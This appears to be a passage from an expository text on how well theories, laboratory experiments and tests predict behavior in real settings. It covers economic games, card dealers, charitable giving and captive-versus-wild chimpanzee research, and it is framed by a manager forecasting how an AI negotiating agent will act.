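For the theory that predicted zero, S² is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. M is 0.30, because in 30% of cases the prediction is off by 1 and in the rest it is right. The ENO is therefore 0.21/0.09 = 2.3, so three real negotiations would predict the next one better than the theory does. The criterion gives the same number when there is no transfer gap, because a test with q = p is more accurate than the theory once n exceeds p(1 − p)/(t − p)².

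A manager can also use the ENO to combine the two forecasts. After m observations, the theory should get a weight of ENO/(ENO + m) if its errors are unrelated to those of the sample. After seven real negotiations, the theory above would still get a quarter of the weight. The rule assumes that the observations come from the situation the manager wants to predict, so it gives too much weight to a test with a large transfer gap.

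A low ENO doesn't always mean a theory is inaccurate. A theory that is wrong by ten percentage points has an ENO of 25 when the true rate is 50%, but only about 1 when the true rate is 99%. This is because when nearly every choice is the same, a single observation is usually enough to predict the others well.

Erev and colleagues applied the measure to people playing 40 games similar to the matching game. They drew the chances of winning at random and kept only games whose single equilibrium required both players to vary their choices. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about equilibrium partly because they had picked different games. One player's gain was always the other's loss, which made it harder to object that players cared about something besides their payoffs.

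Each pair played one game 500 times, for 4 cents a win, and the pair's average over those rounds counted as one observation. The researchers used 30 games to set the parameters of several learning models. They tested every model's predictions on the other ten games, each played by nine pairs.

| Model | ENO, first 100 rounds | ENO, last 100 rounds | ENO, all 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.74 | 1.36 | 0.79 |
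| Reinforcement learning (players repeat what has paid off) | 37.4 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Normalized fictitious play (players respond to the opponent's past choices) | 7.1 | 107.1 | 13.6 |

Over the full 500 rounds, watching one pair predicted the next pair's play better than equilibrium did. Equilibrium did better than one pair only in the last 100 rounds, and even then watching two pairs was better. This fits the evolutive reading, on which players approach equilibrium through experience. But both learning models in the table predicted a new pair better than the average of all nine pairs in the experiment would have, so equilibrium's result in the first row doesn't show that experiments predict better than theory in general.

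The learning model with the most parameters fitted the first 30 games most closely but predicted the ten new games slightly worse than several simpler models did.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that predict facts about people. It estimates how much survey data a conventional machine-learning method would need to match the language model's accuracy: about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A forecaster's ENO can differ this much between questions, so an ENO measured for one game is weak evidence of its ENO for another.

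### Completeness and restrictiveness

Even the best possible forecast will have some error, because people facing the same choice choose differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory with the best forecast that the available information allows:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

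A theory scores 0% if it predicts only as well as a naive guess, and 100% if nobody could improve on it without new information. The prediction that the purchasing agent would never accept a worse price scores below 0%, because a guess of 50% would have been closer.

The researchers find the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that lists the average of what other people did in each situation. The table relies only on experimental data, and it needs many observations of every situation.

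The first example uses 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 Swiss students, who each stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The naive forecast, the lottery's average payout, had a squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, reduced this to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, which also lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reached 67.38, and the lookup table reached 65.58. Expected utility theory was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%. Almost all of prospect theory's remaining error was also present in the lookup table's predictions.

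Completeness depends on which situations the researcher includes. The second example, about people playing unfamiliar games for the first time, uses the cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others respond to a mixture of less sophisticated players. The model was 68% complete across games in which no choice was always worse than another. It was 97% complete in games where the best reply to random play was much better than the alternatives, so a theorist who was free to choose the games could report either figure.

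A theory might also score well because it could have fitted any behavior, which was Shaked's complaint about inequity aversion. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure this flexibility by generating random patterns of behavior that obey a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fitting the theory's parameters to each pattern. The theory's restrictiveness is its remaining error as a fraction of the naive forecast's error, averaged over the patterns. A theory that can fit every pattern exactly scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive forecast on any of them scores 1.

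Prospect theory was quite unrestrictive. Even a version with only three parameters fitted most of the invented data well, so its 95% score with real people is less impressive than it looks. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted most invented data badly and real play much better, which is good evidence that it describes something about people. An even simpler model assumes that everyone responds, with some mistakes, as if the opponent were choosing at random. It fitted the invented data worse than the cognitive hierarchy model did, and real play better.

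To apply the criterion, the theorist must commit to a single value of t before the deployment data arrive. A theory with free parameters can't be scored until someone fixes them, and the folk theorem can't be scored until someone picks one of the many rates of cooperation it permits.

### Carrying a forecast to new situations

The manager has test results for some negotiations and needs forecasts for others. One option is to assume the rate will be the same. Another is to use the results to set a theory's parameters, then use the theory to derive the rate in the new situation. A third is to train a flexible machine-learning method to find patterns in the results.

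*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the second and third options on lottery valuations from 44 groups of people. When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same group, the machine-learning methods were more accurate than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

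They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted to the new group's own data. Prospect theory and the random forest did about equally well when the transfer was easy, with a ratio of 1.02 at the 5th percentile for both. The random forest's failures were much worse, with a ratio of 6.42 at the 95th percentile, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

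Machine learning predicted as well as theory for new people but did badly on new lotteries. When the researchers restricted the comparison to 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had valued the same 27 lotteries, the gap in transfer error disappeared. The gap therefore doesn't come from flexible methods learning the quirks of one group of people.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit that fact exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. The same person is then offered a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11 because it includes a rule for how prizes and probabilities affect value, while the tree still predicts $3.

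A tester who finds a rate of 50% in one kind of negotiation and forecasts 50% everywhere is in the same position as that tree. The forecast does little harm if the real negotiations resemble the trial ones, but a lot if the stakes or alternatives differ. When they differ, it would be better to fit a theory to the test results, as long as the agent's choices depend on the payoffs and not on how someone describes the game. This property is called portability, and researchers have to measure it separately for language models.

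Andrews and colleagues also show how to use past errors before p is known. If the new situation comes from the same population as the earlier ones, the largest transfer error seen so far can serve as an upper limit on the next one. With 44 earlier situations, the next error will stay within that limit with a probability of at least 96%. With ten, the guaranteed probability falls to 82%, and collecting more data within each situation doesn't raise it. The guarantee doesn't hold if the new situation is of a different kind, as it might be after the company switches to a new model.

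### A test on 1,500 new games

Manning and Horton used a language model to apply a theory to situations it had never covered. They started with the 11–20 game, in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

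The researchers wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had fewer than 200 human choices from the original game, and they found the mixture of prompts whose answers best matched those choices. They then checked that the mixture also worked on variants of the game. Months later, they varied the rules to create 883,320 games, almost all new, and drew 1,500 at random. They preregistered the experiment's design and main analysis before collecting the human data.

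On average, the agents built this way assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as Nash equilibrium did. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, a comparison the researchers added after preregistration, and 1.54 against GPT-4o without special instructions.

The advantage over a uniform guess, which treats every allowed number as equally likely, was only 1.22. This implies that the uniform guess predicted better than equilibrium, by a factor of about 1.13. Equilibrium did this badly even though the researchers had allowed for players choosing at random 20% of the time. Without that allowance, a single choice that equilibrium ruled out would have given it an infinitely bad score.

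The poor result may be partly due to the rule for choosing among equilibria. Only 467 of the games had exactly one equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and one game had 10,051. The researchers used an established selection procedure, but another might have done better or worse.

The experiment tested predictions about people, so the results don't show how GPT-4o would bargain on its own behalf. If anything, they are a reason not to assume that it plays as people do, since without special instructions it predicted human choices less well than equilibrium did. The design would also work for AI agents. A tester could define the population of negotiations an agent may face, draw some at random, and compare the forecasts on those, so that neither side could pick favorable cases.

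### Level, direction and ranking

Everything so far has concerned the level of a behavior, or how often it happens. The manager needs the level to budget for losses from bad deals. To decide whether to let suppliers impose deadlines, the manager needs the direction of an effect, meaning whether deadlines make bad deals more or less common. And to choose between two vendors' agents, it is enough to know their ranking. One forecast can be poor for the first purpose and good for the other two, as in this invented example:

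| | Real rate of bad deals | Rate in a large test | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, no deadline | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Agent A, deadline | 35% | 80% | 0% |
| Agent B, no deadline | 15% | 60% | 0% |

The theory's prediction is closer to the real rate than the test's result in every row. But the test correctly shows that deadlines make agent A's deals worse and that agent B is the safer choice, while the theory predicts no difference in either case.

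Direction and ranking need their own scores. For direction, we can count how often a method correctly predicts whether a change will raise or lower the behavior. For ranking, we can count how many pairs of agents it puts in the right order. A coin toss would get half right on either measure. Sample size still matters. With 100 independent choices in each condition, a test of agent A would get the direction of the deadline effect wrong about one time in twenty. Gao and colleagues define one equivalent sample size for predicting outcomes and another for predicting the effect of a change, because a method that predicts outcomes well may not predict effects well.

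A theory can correctly predict the direction of a change even when it gets the levels wrong. In the auditing example, the prediction that a higher fine leads to less checking, not less cheating, could hold even if checking and cheating were both far more common than the theory implies. But theory can't rank two agents with the same payoffs unless someone first measures a difference between them, such as how patient they are.

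A test can rank agents correctly despite a large transfer gap if the gap is similar for all of them. In the table, the gap is 40 points for agent A and 45 for agent B. If agent B's gap were 60 points, its test rate would be 75%, and the manager would buy the wrong agent.

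## Do laboratory games predict what people do outside the laboratory?

Measuring a transfer gap requires observing behavior in both the test and the real setting. Economists have done this with people, mostly using the social-preference games. In a laboratory dictator game, more than 60% of people usually give something away, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took results like this as evidence that concern for others shapes behavior throughout the economy. Levitt and List (2007) argued in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that the games exaggerate how much this concern affects behavior in many markets.

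### A moral term and a wealth term

In Levitt and List's model, a person chooses an action a to maximize

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit. v is the amount of money at stake, n is the strength of the social norm or law against the action, and s is scrutiny, meaning who is watching and how closely. W and M can both differ from person to person.

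When a choice has no moral side, such as picking between a stock fund and a bond fund, the model's moral term, M, drops out and the person simply maximizes wealth. Otherwise, the person gives up some profit to act more morally, and gives up more when the norm is stronger or the scrutiny closer. The model therefore predicts the direction of the error in laboratory results. Because participants know that an experimenter is recording their choices, it predicts that they will act more generously than they would in an anonymous market, but perhaps less generously than they do in front of their children.

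The effect of the stakes is less certain. More money makes selfishness more profitable, but it can also make it more shameful, as people forgive shoplifting more easily than the embezzlement of millions. A simple version of the model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a dictator gives away a share a of v dollars and feels a moral cost for falling short of an even split:

U = v(1 − a) − c · v^k · (½ − a)²

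Here c combines the norm and the scrutiny, and k sets how fast the moral cost grows with the stakes. Unless the result is negative, in which case the dictator gives nothing, the best share is

a = ½ − v^(1−k) / (2c)

Closer scrutiny raises c and so raises giving. Higher stakes reduce the share given if k is below 1, increase it if k is above 1, and don't change it if k is 1. Levitt and List expect higher stakes to reduce the share in most cases.

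The laboratory evidence here mostly suggests that people give less when they are less closely observed and when the stakes are higher. In one dictator game with $10, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3. When the procedure prevented even the experimenter from learning who had given what, only 12 of 77 did, though two other teams reported data that cast doubt on this result. Raising the stakes from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the total in one experiment, while another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

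Norms are hard to control in an experiment because participants bring them from everyday life. Researchers ran almost identical games in 15 small-scale societies and found that behavior varied greatly between them. One group, the Orma, recognized that the public goods game resembled the *harambee*, a collection in which households contribute to a new road or school, and gave generously.

The list of permitted actions can matter as much as any of these factors. In the usual dictator game, the most selfish choice is to keep all the money. When experimenters also let dictators take up to $10 from the other player, dictators gave little. This drop in giving is hard to explain if the usual game measures a fixed amount of altruism.

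### The card dealers

In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (2006), List had already tested how scrutiny affects people who trade sports cards for a living. The experiments used the gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Better quality costs the seller more, and the rules don't require it, so a self-interested seller should choose the lowest quality at every price.

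List first had experienced dealers play an abstract trading game in a laboratory. Dealers who received higher offers chose higher quality, as students usually do. He then had dealers sell real baseball cards in the laboratory. A card's value depends heavily on small flaws that untrained buyers can't see, so professionals graded the cards afterward. Again, buyers who paid more got better cards.

Finally, List sent buyers to the dealers' tables at a card show with instructions to offer different prices. The dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. When a buyer probably couldn't have a card graded, or was unlikely to come back, the price offered had little statistical relationship to the card's quality. The same group of traders who had rewarded generous buyers in the laboratory mostly stopped doing so at the show.

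List also compared local dealers, who were likely to meet the buyer again, with visiting dealers, who were not. The data covered the periods before a grading service was announced, after the announcement, and once the service was running. Before the announcement, neither group rewarded a higher price with higher quality. Dealers supplied high quality only when buyers could verify it and a long-term relationship was possible. This agrees with the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of losing future business deters cheating only if the other side can observe it.

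For one-off sales of ungraded cards, then, the selfish derivation predicted the dealers' behavior better than an experiment on dealers had. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes an even clearer case. Winking and Mizer ran one dictator game in a laboratory and another in a natural setting, where people didn't know they were being studied. The laboratory participants made the usual substantial gifts, but everyone in the natural setting kept all the money, so the theory error there was zero.

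### Camerer's reply

The experimental economist Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List in 2011 with a reanalysis of List's data. Camerer agreed that, for the same prices, dealers supplied lower quality on the floor than in the laboratory. But by Al-Ubaydli and List's account, he concentrated on the small part of the data in which the two settings matched most closely, and used less common statistical tests. Some of List's results went from significant to marginally significant. Camerer also pointed out that in some conditions dealers on the floor rewarded high prices more than dealers in the laboratory did.

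Al-Ubaydli and List accept that last point and say List's explanation implies it, since a local dealer whose cards can be graded has good reason to treat a generous buyer well. They argue that the evidence for the explanation comes from comparing dealers who have strong reasons to protect their reputations with dealers who have weak ones, and that Camerer's subset leaves out most of this evidence. This seems right. Their defense of List's statistics is less convincing. They report how rarely the tests in question appear in Camerer's work and in four leading journals, which doesn't show that the tests were wrong for these data. Simulations comparing the tests would have been a better answer, but they decided that these would be unproductive.

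Camerer's broader objection was that being watched is the only unavoidable feature of a laboratory experiment, at least under American rules on human subjects. Experimenters can change the stakes, the wording or the participants to match the setting of interest. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that people also have to agree to take part, and that those who agree are unusual. Slonim and colleagues invited 892 economics students to a laboratory experiment and compared those who came with those who didn't. The participants had less money and more free time, and they did volunteer work more often, with overrepresentation of more than two to one on several of these measures. In their own field experiments, however, Al-Ubaydli and List have not found that selection matters much. Some of the card dealers turned down the laboratory sessions, and List later observed them on the floor without their knowledge.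 They were less generous to buyers than the dealers who had agreed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Camerer also separated two purposes of experiments. On the policy view, an experiment should help forecast behavior in a particular setting, which is what the purchasing manager needs. On the science view, it tests a general principle, and it doesn't matter whether the result carries over to any given setting. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, doubt that even the second kind of experiment can avoid the question of whether results carry over, because a general principle should also hold in other settings that share the relevant features.

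### The direction of an effect and its size

Kessler and Vesterlund think that much of the dispute was about the wrong claim, that the size of a laboratory effect will reappear outside the laboratory. Few experimenters expect this, because every experiment leaves things out, but they do expect the direction of the effect to reappear.

To make the difference precise, Kessler and Vesterlund borrow a framework from Falk and Heckman (2009), who write an outcome Y as a function of everything that causes it:

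Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

An experiment varies one cause of an outcome and holds the others fixed at their laboratory levels. The effect will be the same size elsewhere only if the other causes don't alter it (separability) and each extra unit of the varied cause has the same effect wherever one starts (linearity). Few real situations satisfy both conditions. The effect will have the same direction elsewhere if increasing the varied cause always moves the outcome the same way, whatever the levels of the other causes.

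Kessler and Vesterlund use auctions as an example. When bidders compete for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue, and publishing information about the item's value lowered it. Kessler and Vesterlund expect oil executives to respond in the same directions but by different amounts. Levitt and List had already said that the direction of an effect probably generalizes even when its size does not, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests.

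Al-Ubaydli and List describe some cases in which an effect found in the laboratory did not have the same direction outside it. For example, laboratory studies had found that violent films make viewers more aggressive. Dahl and DellaVigna compared this with evidence from outside the laboratory, where people who go to a violent film also spend a few hours in a cinema instead of somewhere they might get into a fight. The experiments had left out this second effect, which reduced violence by more than the films increased it.

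Rondeau and List found little evidence in the laboratory that announcing a large initial gift increases the total that others give. But when they tried it in fundraising with 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, it worked well.

An effect can also wear off. Gneezy and List gave some workers an unexpected raise, and those workers were more productive at first, as laboratory gift-exchange experiments would suggest. By the fourth hour the difference had disappeared. Camerer rightly counts the first hour as a success for the laboratory, but that early result would have misled an employer deciding whether higher pay would improve a year's work.

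Such examples can't show how often effects reverse direction outside the laboratory, because people choose which examples to cite. A large collection of effects is better evidence. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, compared laboratory and field estimates of 217 psychological effects, taken from earlier reviews. How well the estimates matched depended heavily on the subfield. Laboratory results were the most reliable guide to field results in industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work. Effects from social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction. Large laboratory effects also held up better than small or medium ones. Experiments on generosity probably have more in common with social psychology than with studies of job performance, so a small effect in such an experiment is weak evidence even about the direction of the effect outside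 the laboratory.

### Whether generous players are generous elsewhere

To find out whether a game at least identifies the more generous people, researchers have to observe the same individuals in both places.

Benz and Meier compared students' giving inside and outside the laboratory. The University of Zurich regularly asks its students to give to two social funds. In the laboratory, Benz and Meier gave students money and asked them to give to the same funds. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, students who gave more in one setting tended to give more in the other. But students who had never given to the funds before gave 75% of their laboratory money, so the experiment was a poor guide to how much students gave outside the laboratory.

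That study's laboratory task closely resembled the real one. The usual games are more abstract. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested several of them on 363 people in London. Participants came on three days of the same week. On the second day they played seven one-shot games: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a public goods game. On the third day they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. On the way out, each participant met a research assistant who made one of five requests.

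- Help carry two large but light boxes to the basement (88% agreed).
- Lend a phone for a quick call (70%).
- Donate to a children's charity (58%).
- Donate to an environmental charity (33%).
- Donate to the laboratory's own research (50%).

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behavior outside the laboratory, including some that pooled the three requests for money. Only one was significant at the 5% level. If the games had no predictive power, chance would produce two or three significant correlations on average.

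Each person faced only one request, so the individual tests were small. With 50 people, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 little more than a quarter of the time. The pooled comparison of 180 people also found no significant correlation. It is more informative because it would detect a correlation of 0.2 about three-quarters of the time for the decisions that everyone had made. A strong link is therefore unlikely, though there may well be a weak one.

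Most of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, and six were above 0.4, so something about the players was stable from game to game. But it didn't extend to their behavior in the corridor outside. This is a problem for construct validity, because the games might measure how people approach economic experiments more than how they treat others.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed earlier studies that had compared games with field behavior. In the version they published in 2019, 39.7% of the correlations were significant and the average was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in how people play account for about 2% of the variation in what they do outside the laboratory. Many more results were significant than chance would produce. However, researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than a failure to find one, so the true average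 is probably lower.

### Making the game more like the field

If abstract games predict poorly because they leave out context, adding it back should improve their predictions. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested this with 440 people, mainly current and former students. A few days after a first laboratory session, participants returned for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. As they left through a campus square, an assistant with a collection bucket asked them to give to a charity.

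The researchers prepared four versions of the dictator game for the first session, each with about €5 to divide. In the first, the standard game, the recipient was another participant. In the second, the recipient was a charity similar to the one in the square. In the third, participants first earned the money by typing strings of characters into a computer. In the fourth, they also earned the money, but met a person with a bucket at the laboratory door instead of entering an amount on a screen. The same people played the first two versions, and separate groups played the third and fourth.

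| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square | Gave something in the game | Same group, gave something in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 75% | 44% |
| Charity as recipient | 0.18 | 85% | 44% |
| Earned money added | 0.58 | 53% | 41% |
| Request in person added | 0.65 | 60% | 50% |

Earning the money made by far the largest difference. People seem to give more freely when an experimenter has just handed them money than when they have worked for it. Making the recipient a charity made the game more like the situation in the square, but it didn't improve the correlation and it widened the gap in the level of giving. The final increase, from 0.58 to 0.65, was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the researchers added the features in a fixed order, we can't tell whether earned money would have helped as much if the recipient had been another student.

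The 0.65 also needs some care because, by the fourth version, the game was nearly the same request as the one in the square, and participants heard the two only days apart. Some may have repeated their earlier decision, or felt that they had already given. Control groups who had played no game donated similar amounts overall, which suggests that playing didn't change the average donation, but this doesn't rule out that individuals tried to be consistent.

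If people cared only about money, nobody would give. The table shows that this prediction is wrong by 41 to 50 percentage points. The standard game was wrong by 31 points and the last version by 10. All four versions of the game predicted the share of people who gave more accurately than the selfish theory did, although the second was only narrowly better. A guess of 50% would have been more accurate than any of the four.

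The improvement did not extend to other kinds of generosity. A few weeks later, the researchers emailed participants about volunteering for charities and recorded how far each person followed the links. This measure's correlation was 0.16 with the standard game and −0.04 and 0.03 with the two versions that used earned money. None of these could be distinguished from zero. Donations in the square and interest in volunteering were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people, so it would be hard for any single measure of generosity to predict both.

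Stoop and colleagues found that the task mattered more than the location. They had recreational fishermen play a version of the public goods game at a fishing pond and saw little cooperation, although people cooperate readily in the standard laboratory version. When they ran the same version in both places, the results were similar. Behavior changed greatly when they altered the task, even though in theory the change should have made no difference.

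Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that abstract games predict a total across many kinds of behavior fairly well, even though they predict any one kind badly. As with personality questionnaires, the peculiarities of each situation partly cancel out in the total. An abstract game might therefore be a reasonable way to measure a broad tendency. To forecast one behavior in one setting, the tester would do better to copy that setting, starting with the source of the money.

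### What the games are supposed to predict

Defenders of the games can dismiss almost any failed prediction by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behavior, and it is easy to explain a correlation after finding it. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) tried to establish what researchers expect the games to predict. They read 52 papers that used the games, all from the most prestigious economics journals, and found that 34 named at least one real setting to which the results should apply. They then used a language model to help extend the search to 433 papers in six other journals, and surveyed 89 people from the mailing list of a leading association of experimental economists.

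The three sources broadly agreed. Charity made up 48% of the examples that the surveyed economists gave for the dictator game, and negotiations were the largest category for the ultimatum game, at 23%. For the trust game, financial markets and investment were mentioned as often as social and household life. Environmental policy and taxation ranked high for the public goods game. These are expectations, and experts could share a mistaken one, but they make it harder for researchers to see the result first and then choose which behavior the game should predict.

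They also change how much the earlier failures count. Economists expect the dictator game to predict charitable giving more than any other behavior, so an unfair test can't explain the standard version's correlation of 0.21. The ultimatum game's test was less relevant, because Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared it with carrying boxes, lending a phone and giving to charity, none of which involves bargaining. Its failure to predict these is weak evidence about whether a person who refuses low offers in the game will negotiate hard at work, which is the closest human equivalent of the purchasing manager's question.

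### Levels, directions and rankings

Among laboratory results, market prices have matched levels outside the laboratory most closely. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in simple laboratory auctions, and within a few rounds prices and quantities were close to those predicted by supply and demand. List later found that prices also tended toward the predicted level when real traders bargained face to face with no auctioneer. In the first version of their paper, Al-Ubaydli and List (2012) expect such agreement when moral concerns are absent, the calculations are easy, experience is unimportant or quick to acquire, it matters little who chose to take part, and the experiment reproduces the important features of the real problem. These are mostly cases in which the moral payoff, M in Levitt and List's model, is close to zero. Theory also predicts well in these cases, so experiments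 add less.

When M matters, whether a game or a selfish derivation gets closer to the real level depends on who is watching. The derivation did better for anonymous gifts and one-off sales of ungraded cards, but worse when someone with a bucket asked for money in person. A forecaster who knows how much scrutiny the real setting involves can therefore reasonably guess which to trust before collecting data there. For an AI agent, the forecaster also needs to ask whether the agent can tell a test from real use.

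Rankings of people are the least reliable of the three when the game is abstract. One of List's later studies suggests that the best test for predicting a ranking may not be the best for predicting a level. List learned from an insider that sellers in an open-air market had secretly agreed to keep their prices up. Sellers deciding whether to keep such an agreement face a prisoner's dilemma. List measured how often they cheated when they didn't know they were being studied, and compared this with the results of a series of experiments ranging from an abstract laboratory game to tests in the market itself.

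Sellers cheated more in the real market than in any of the tightly controlled market tests. The abstract game, which used neutral wording, came closest to the real overall rate of cheating but was poor at predicting which sellers would cheat. The best predictor of that was how often the same seller had cheated in the experiments that included the market context. Only 17 sellers took part in both kinds of setting, so the evidence is limited. If the pattern holds more widely, a regulator estimating how often such agreements break down would learn more from the abstract game, while a seller deciding which partner to trust would learn more from the experiments with market context.

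## Do experiments on captive apes show what apes are like?

Economists could observe the card dealers both in the laboratory and at a card show. Researchers who study apes can rarely make that kind of comparison, because few chimpanzees ever both take part in experiments and live in the wild. Psychologists and primatologists have therefore argued for decades over whether captive apes show what their species is like.

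### Boesch's case

Christophe Boesch worked in African forests for 40 years and studied the wild chimpanzees of Taï, in Côte d'Ivoire. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), he argued that most research comparing humans with chimpanzees had really compared middle-class white Westerners with captive chimpanzees. He gave evidence that mental abilities depend on upbringing, in which case neither group can represent its species.

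Some of this evidence is about people. In the false-belief test, a child sees someone move an object while another person is away, and must predict where the person who was away will look for it. Most middle-class Western children pass by the age of four. Among the Tainae of Papua New Guinea, most were still failing at 14, the oldest age tested. In one American study, 57% of five-year-olds from low-income families passed, compared with 89% in the usual samples. The evidence on apes is thinner, but chimpanzees that grew up alone tend not to recognize themselves in a mirror, while those with a richer social life tend to.

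Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, applied the argument to the work of the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who drew conclusions about chimpanzees in general from seven young captives. Five were hand-reared orphans, and the other two were separated from their mothers after their first year. In one experiment they could get food by pulling a rope or handle, and they often chose one that wasn't connected to the food as readily as one that was. They also begged from a person whose head was covered by a bucket as often as from a person whose eyes they could see.

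Wild chimpanzees face harder versions of these problems. At Taï they crack nuts with stones, and they choose a hammer by sight, taking into account its weight, hardness and how far they must carry it. Boesch (2020), in *Listening to the Appeal from the Wild*, describes how researchers marked every stone heavy enough for the hardest nuts. On average a chimpanzee had five to choose from within a circle of 300 meters, in forest where one can seldom see further than 30 meters. The chimpanzees took the stone closest to the nut tree 63% of the time, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random.

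Povinelli's side replies to such examples that watching an animal succeed doesn't reveal how it succeeds. A monkey might avoid dead branches through long practice, without any general idea of what holds things together. This is a good reason to run experiments on how apes think. But for forecasting whether a wild chimpanzee will pick a usable hammer, the field record is clearly better evidence.

Boesch also objected to how psychologists ran their tests. Children usually sat in the same room as the experimenter, often on a parent's lap. Apes sat behind a barrier, without their mothers, facing an experimenter of another species and using human objects. In 23 studies from the previous ten years that compared the two species directly, the results varied with these conditions.

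| Testing conditions | Studies that judged humans superior |
|---|---|
| Barrier for the apes only | 13 of 16 |
| No such barrier | 1 of 7 |
| Parent present for the children only | 11 of 12 |
| No parent present | 3 of 11 |
| Both the barrier and the parent | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 5 |

The pattern is striking, but it doesn't show that barriers and parents caused the results. The studies covered very different abilities, from grouping shapes on a screen to understanding false beliefs, and researchers may have used barriers and parents mostly for the tasks at which children excel. Boesch's statistical tests did not adjust for this. The use of a human experimenter, another suspected bias, had no detectable relationship with the outcome. To test the effect of a barrier properly, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the task the same, and Boesch knew of nobody who had done that.

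### Tomasello and Call's reply

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who had run many of the experiments that Boesch criticized, replied with three points in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008).

They argued that experimenters do control for most of the procedural differences Boesch listed, including the species of the experimenter. Later work on imitation supports them. Claudio Tennie, Call and Tomasello found that children still copied other people's actions when tested behind bars, and that apes still didn't copy when trained apes demonstrated the actions. Procedure matters more for other abilities. Chimpanzees do better when they have to judge what another chimpanzee knows than when they have to judge what a human knows, so the standard test, which uses a human experimenter, underestimates them.

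They said there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer mental skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. Boesch answered that the impressive abilities found in captive apes are irrelevant, because the question is how much more the animals could have done after a normal life. Wild capuchin monkeys, for instance, chose working tools immediately and outperformed captive ones. Boesch also cited a large literature on how surroundings affect the brain. Chimpanzees raised in a nursery had different brain structure from those raised by their mothers, and the difference was still visible in their 40s.

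Most of that literature compares captive animals with other captive animals. It shows that upbringing matters, which undermines any claim about a whole species based on seven orphans, but it doesn't show that wild apes are better at everything. Zoo orangutans, for example, watch their companions closely more often than wild ones do, which probably helps them learn. Captivity seems to raise scores for some abilities and lower them for others, so nobody can correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

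They also argued that there is no evidence that Western middle-class children differ from others in basic abilities at very early ages. Boesch's evidence doesn't contradict this, because the false-belief results are about children of four and older. Their argument would support comparing apes with one-year-olds but not with five-year-olds.

Tomasello and Call wrote in *Methodological Challenges in the Study of Primate Cognition* that generalizations from captive to natural populations "are never certain". They added that fieldwork is expensive and difficult to repeat, and they proposed shared archives of data and video so that others could check both captive and field studies.

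Only part of this dispute applies to AI agents. A firm that deploys a model gets an exact copy of the one tested, so the complaint about upbringing doesn't apply unless someone trains the model further. The complaint about procedure applies fully, because the tester's prompt, tools and counterparts may differ from the firm's. The complaint about small samples also applies fully. A tester who generalizes from two or three models to all AI agents is doing what Povinelli did with seven chimpanzees.

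### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

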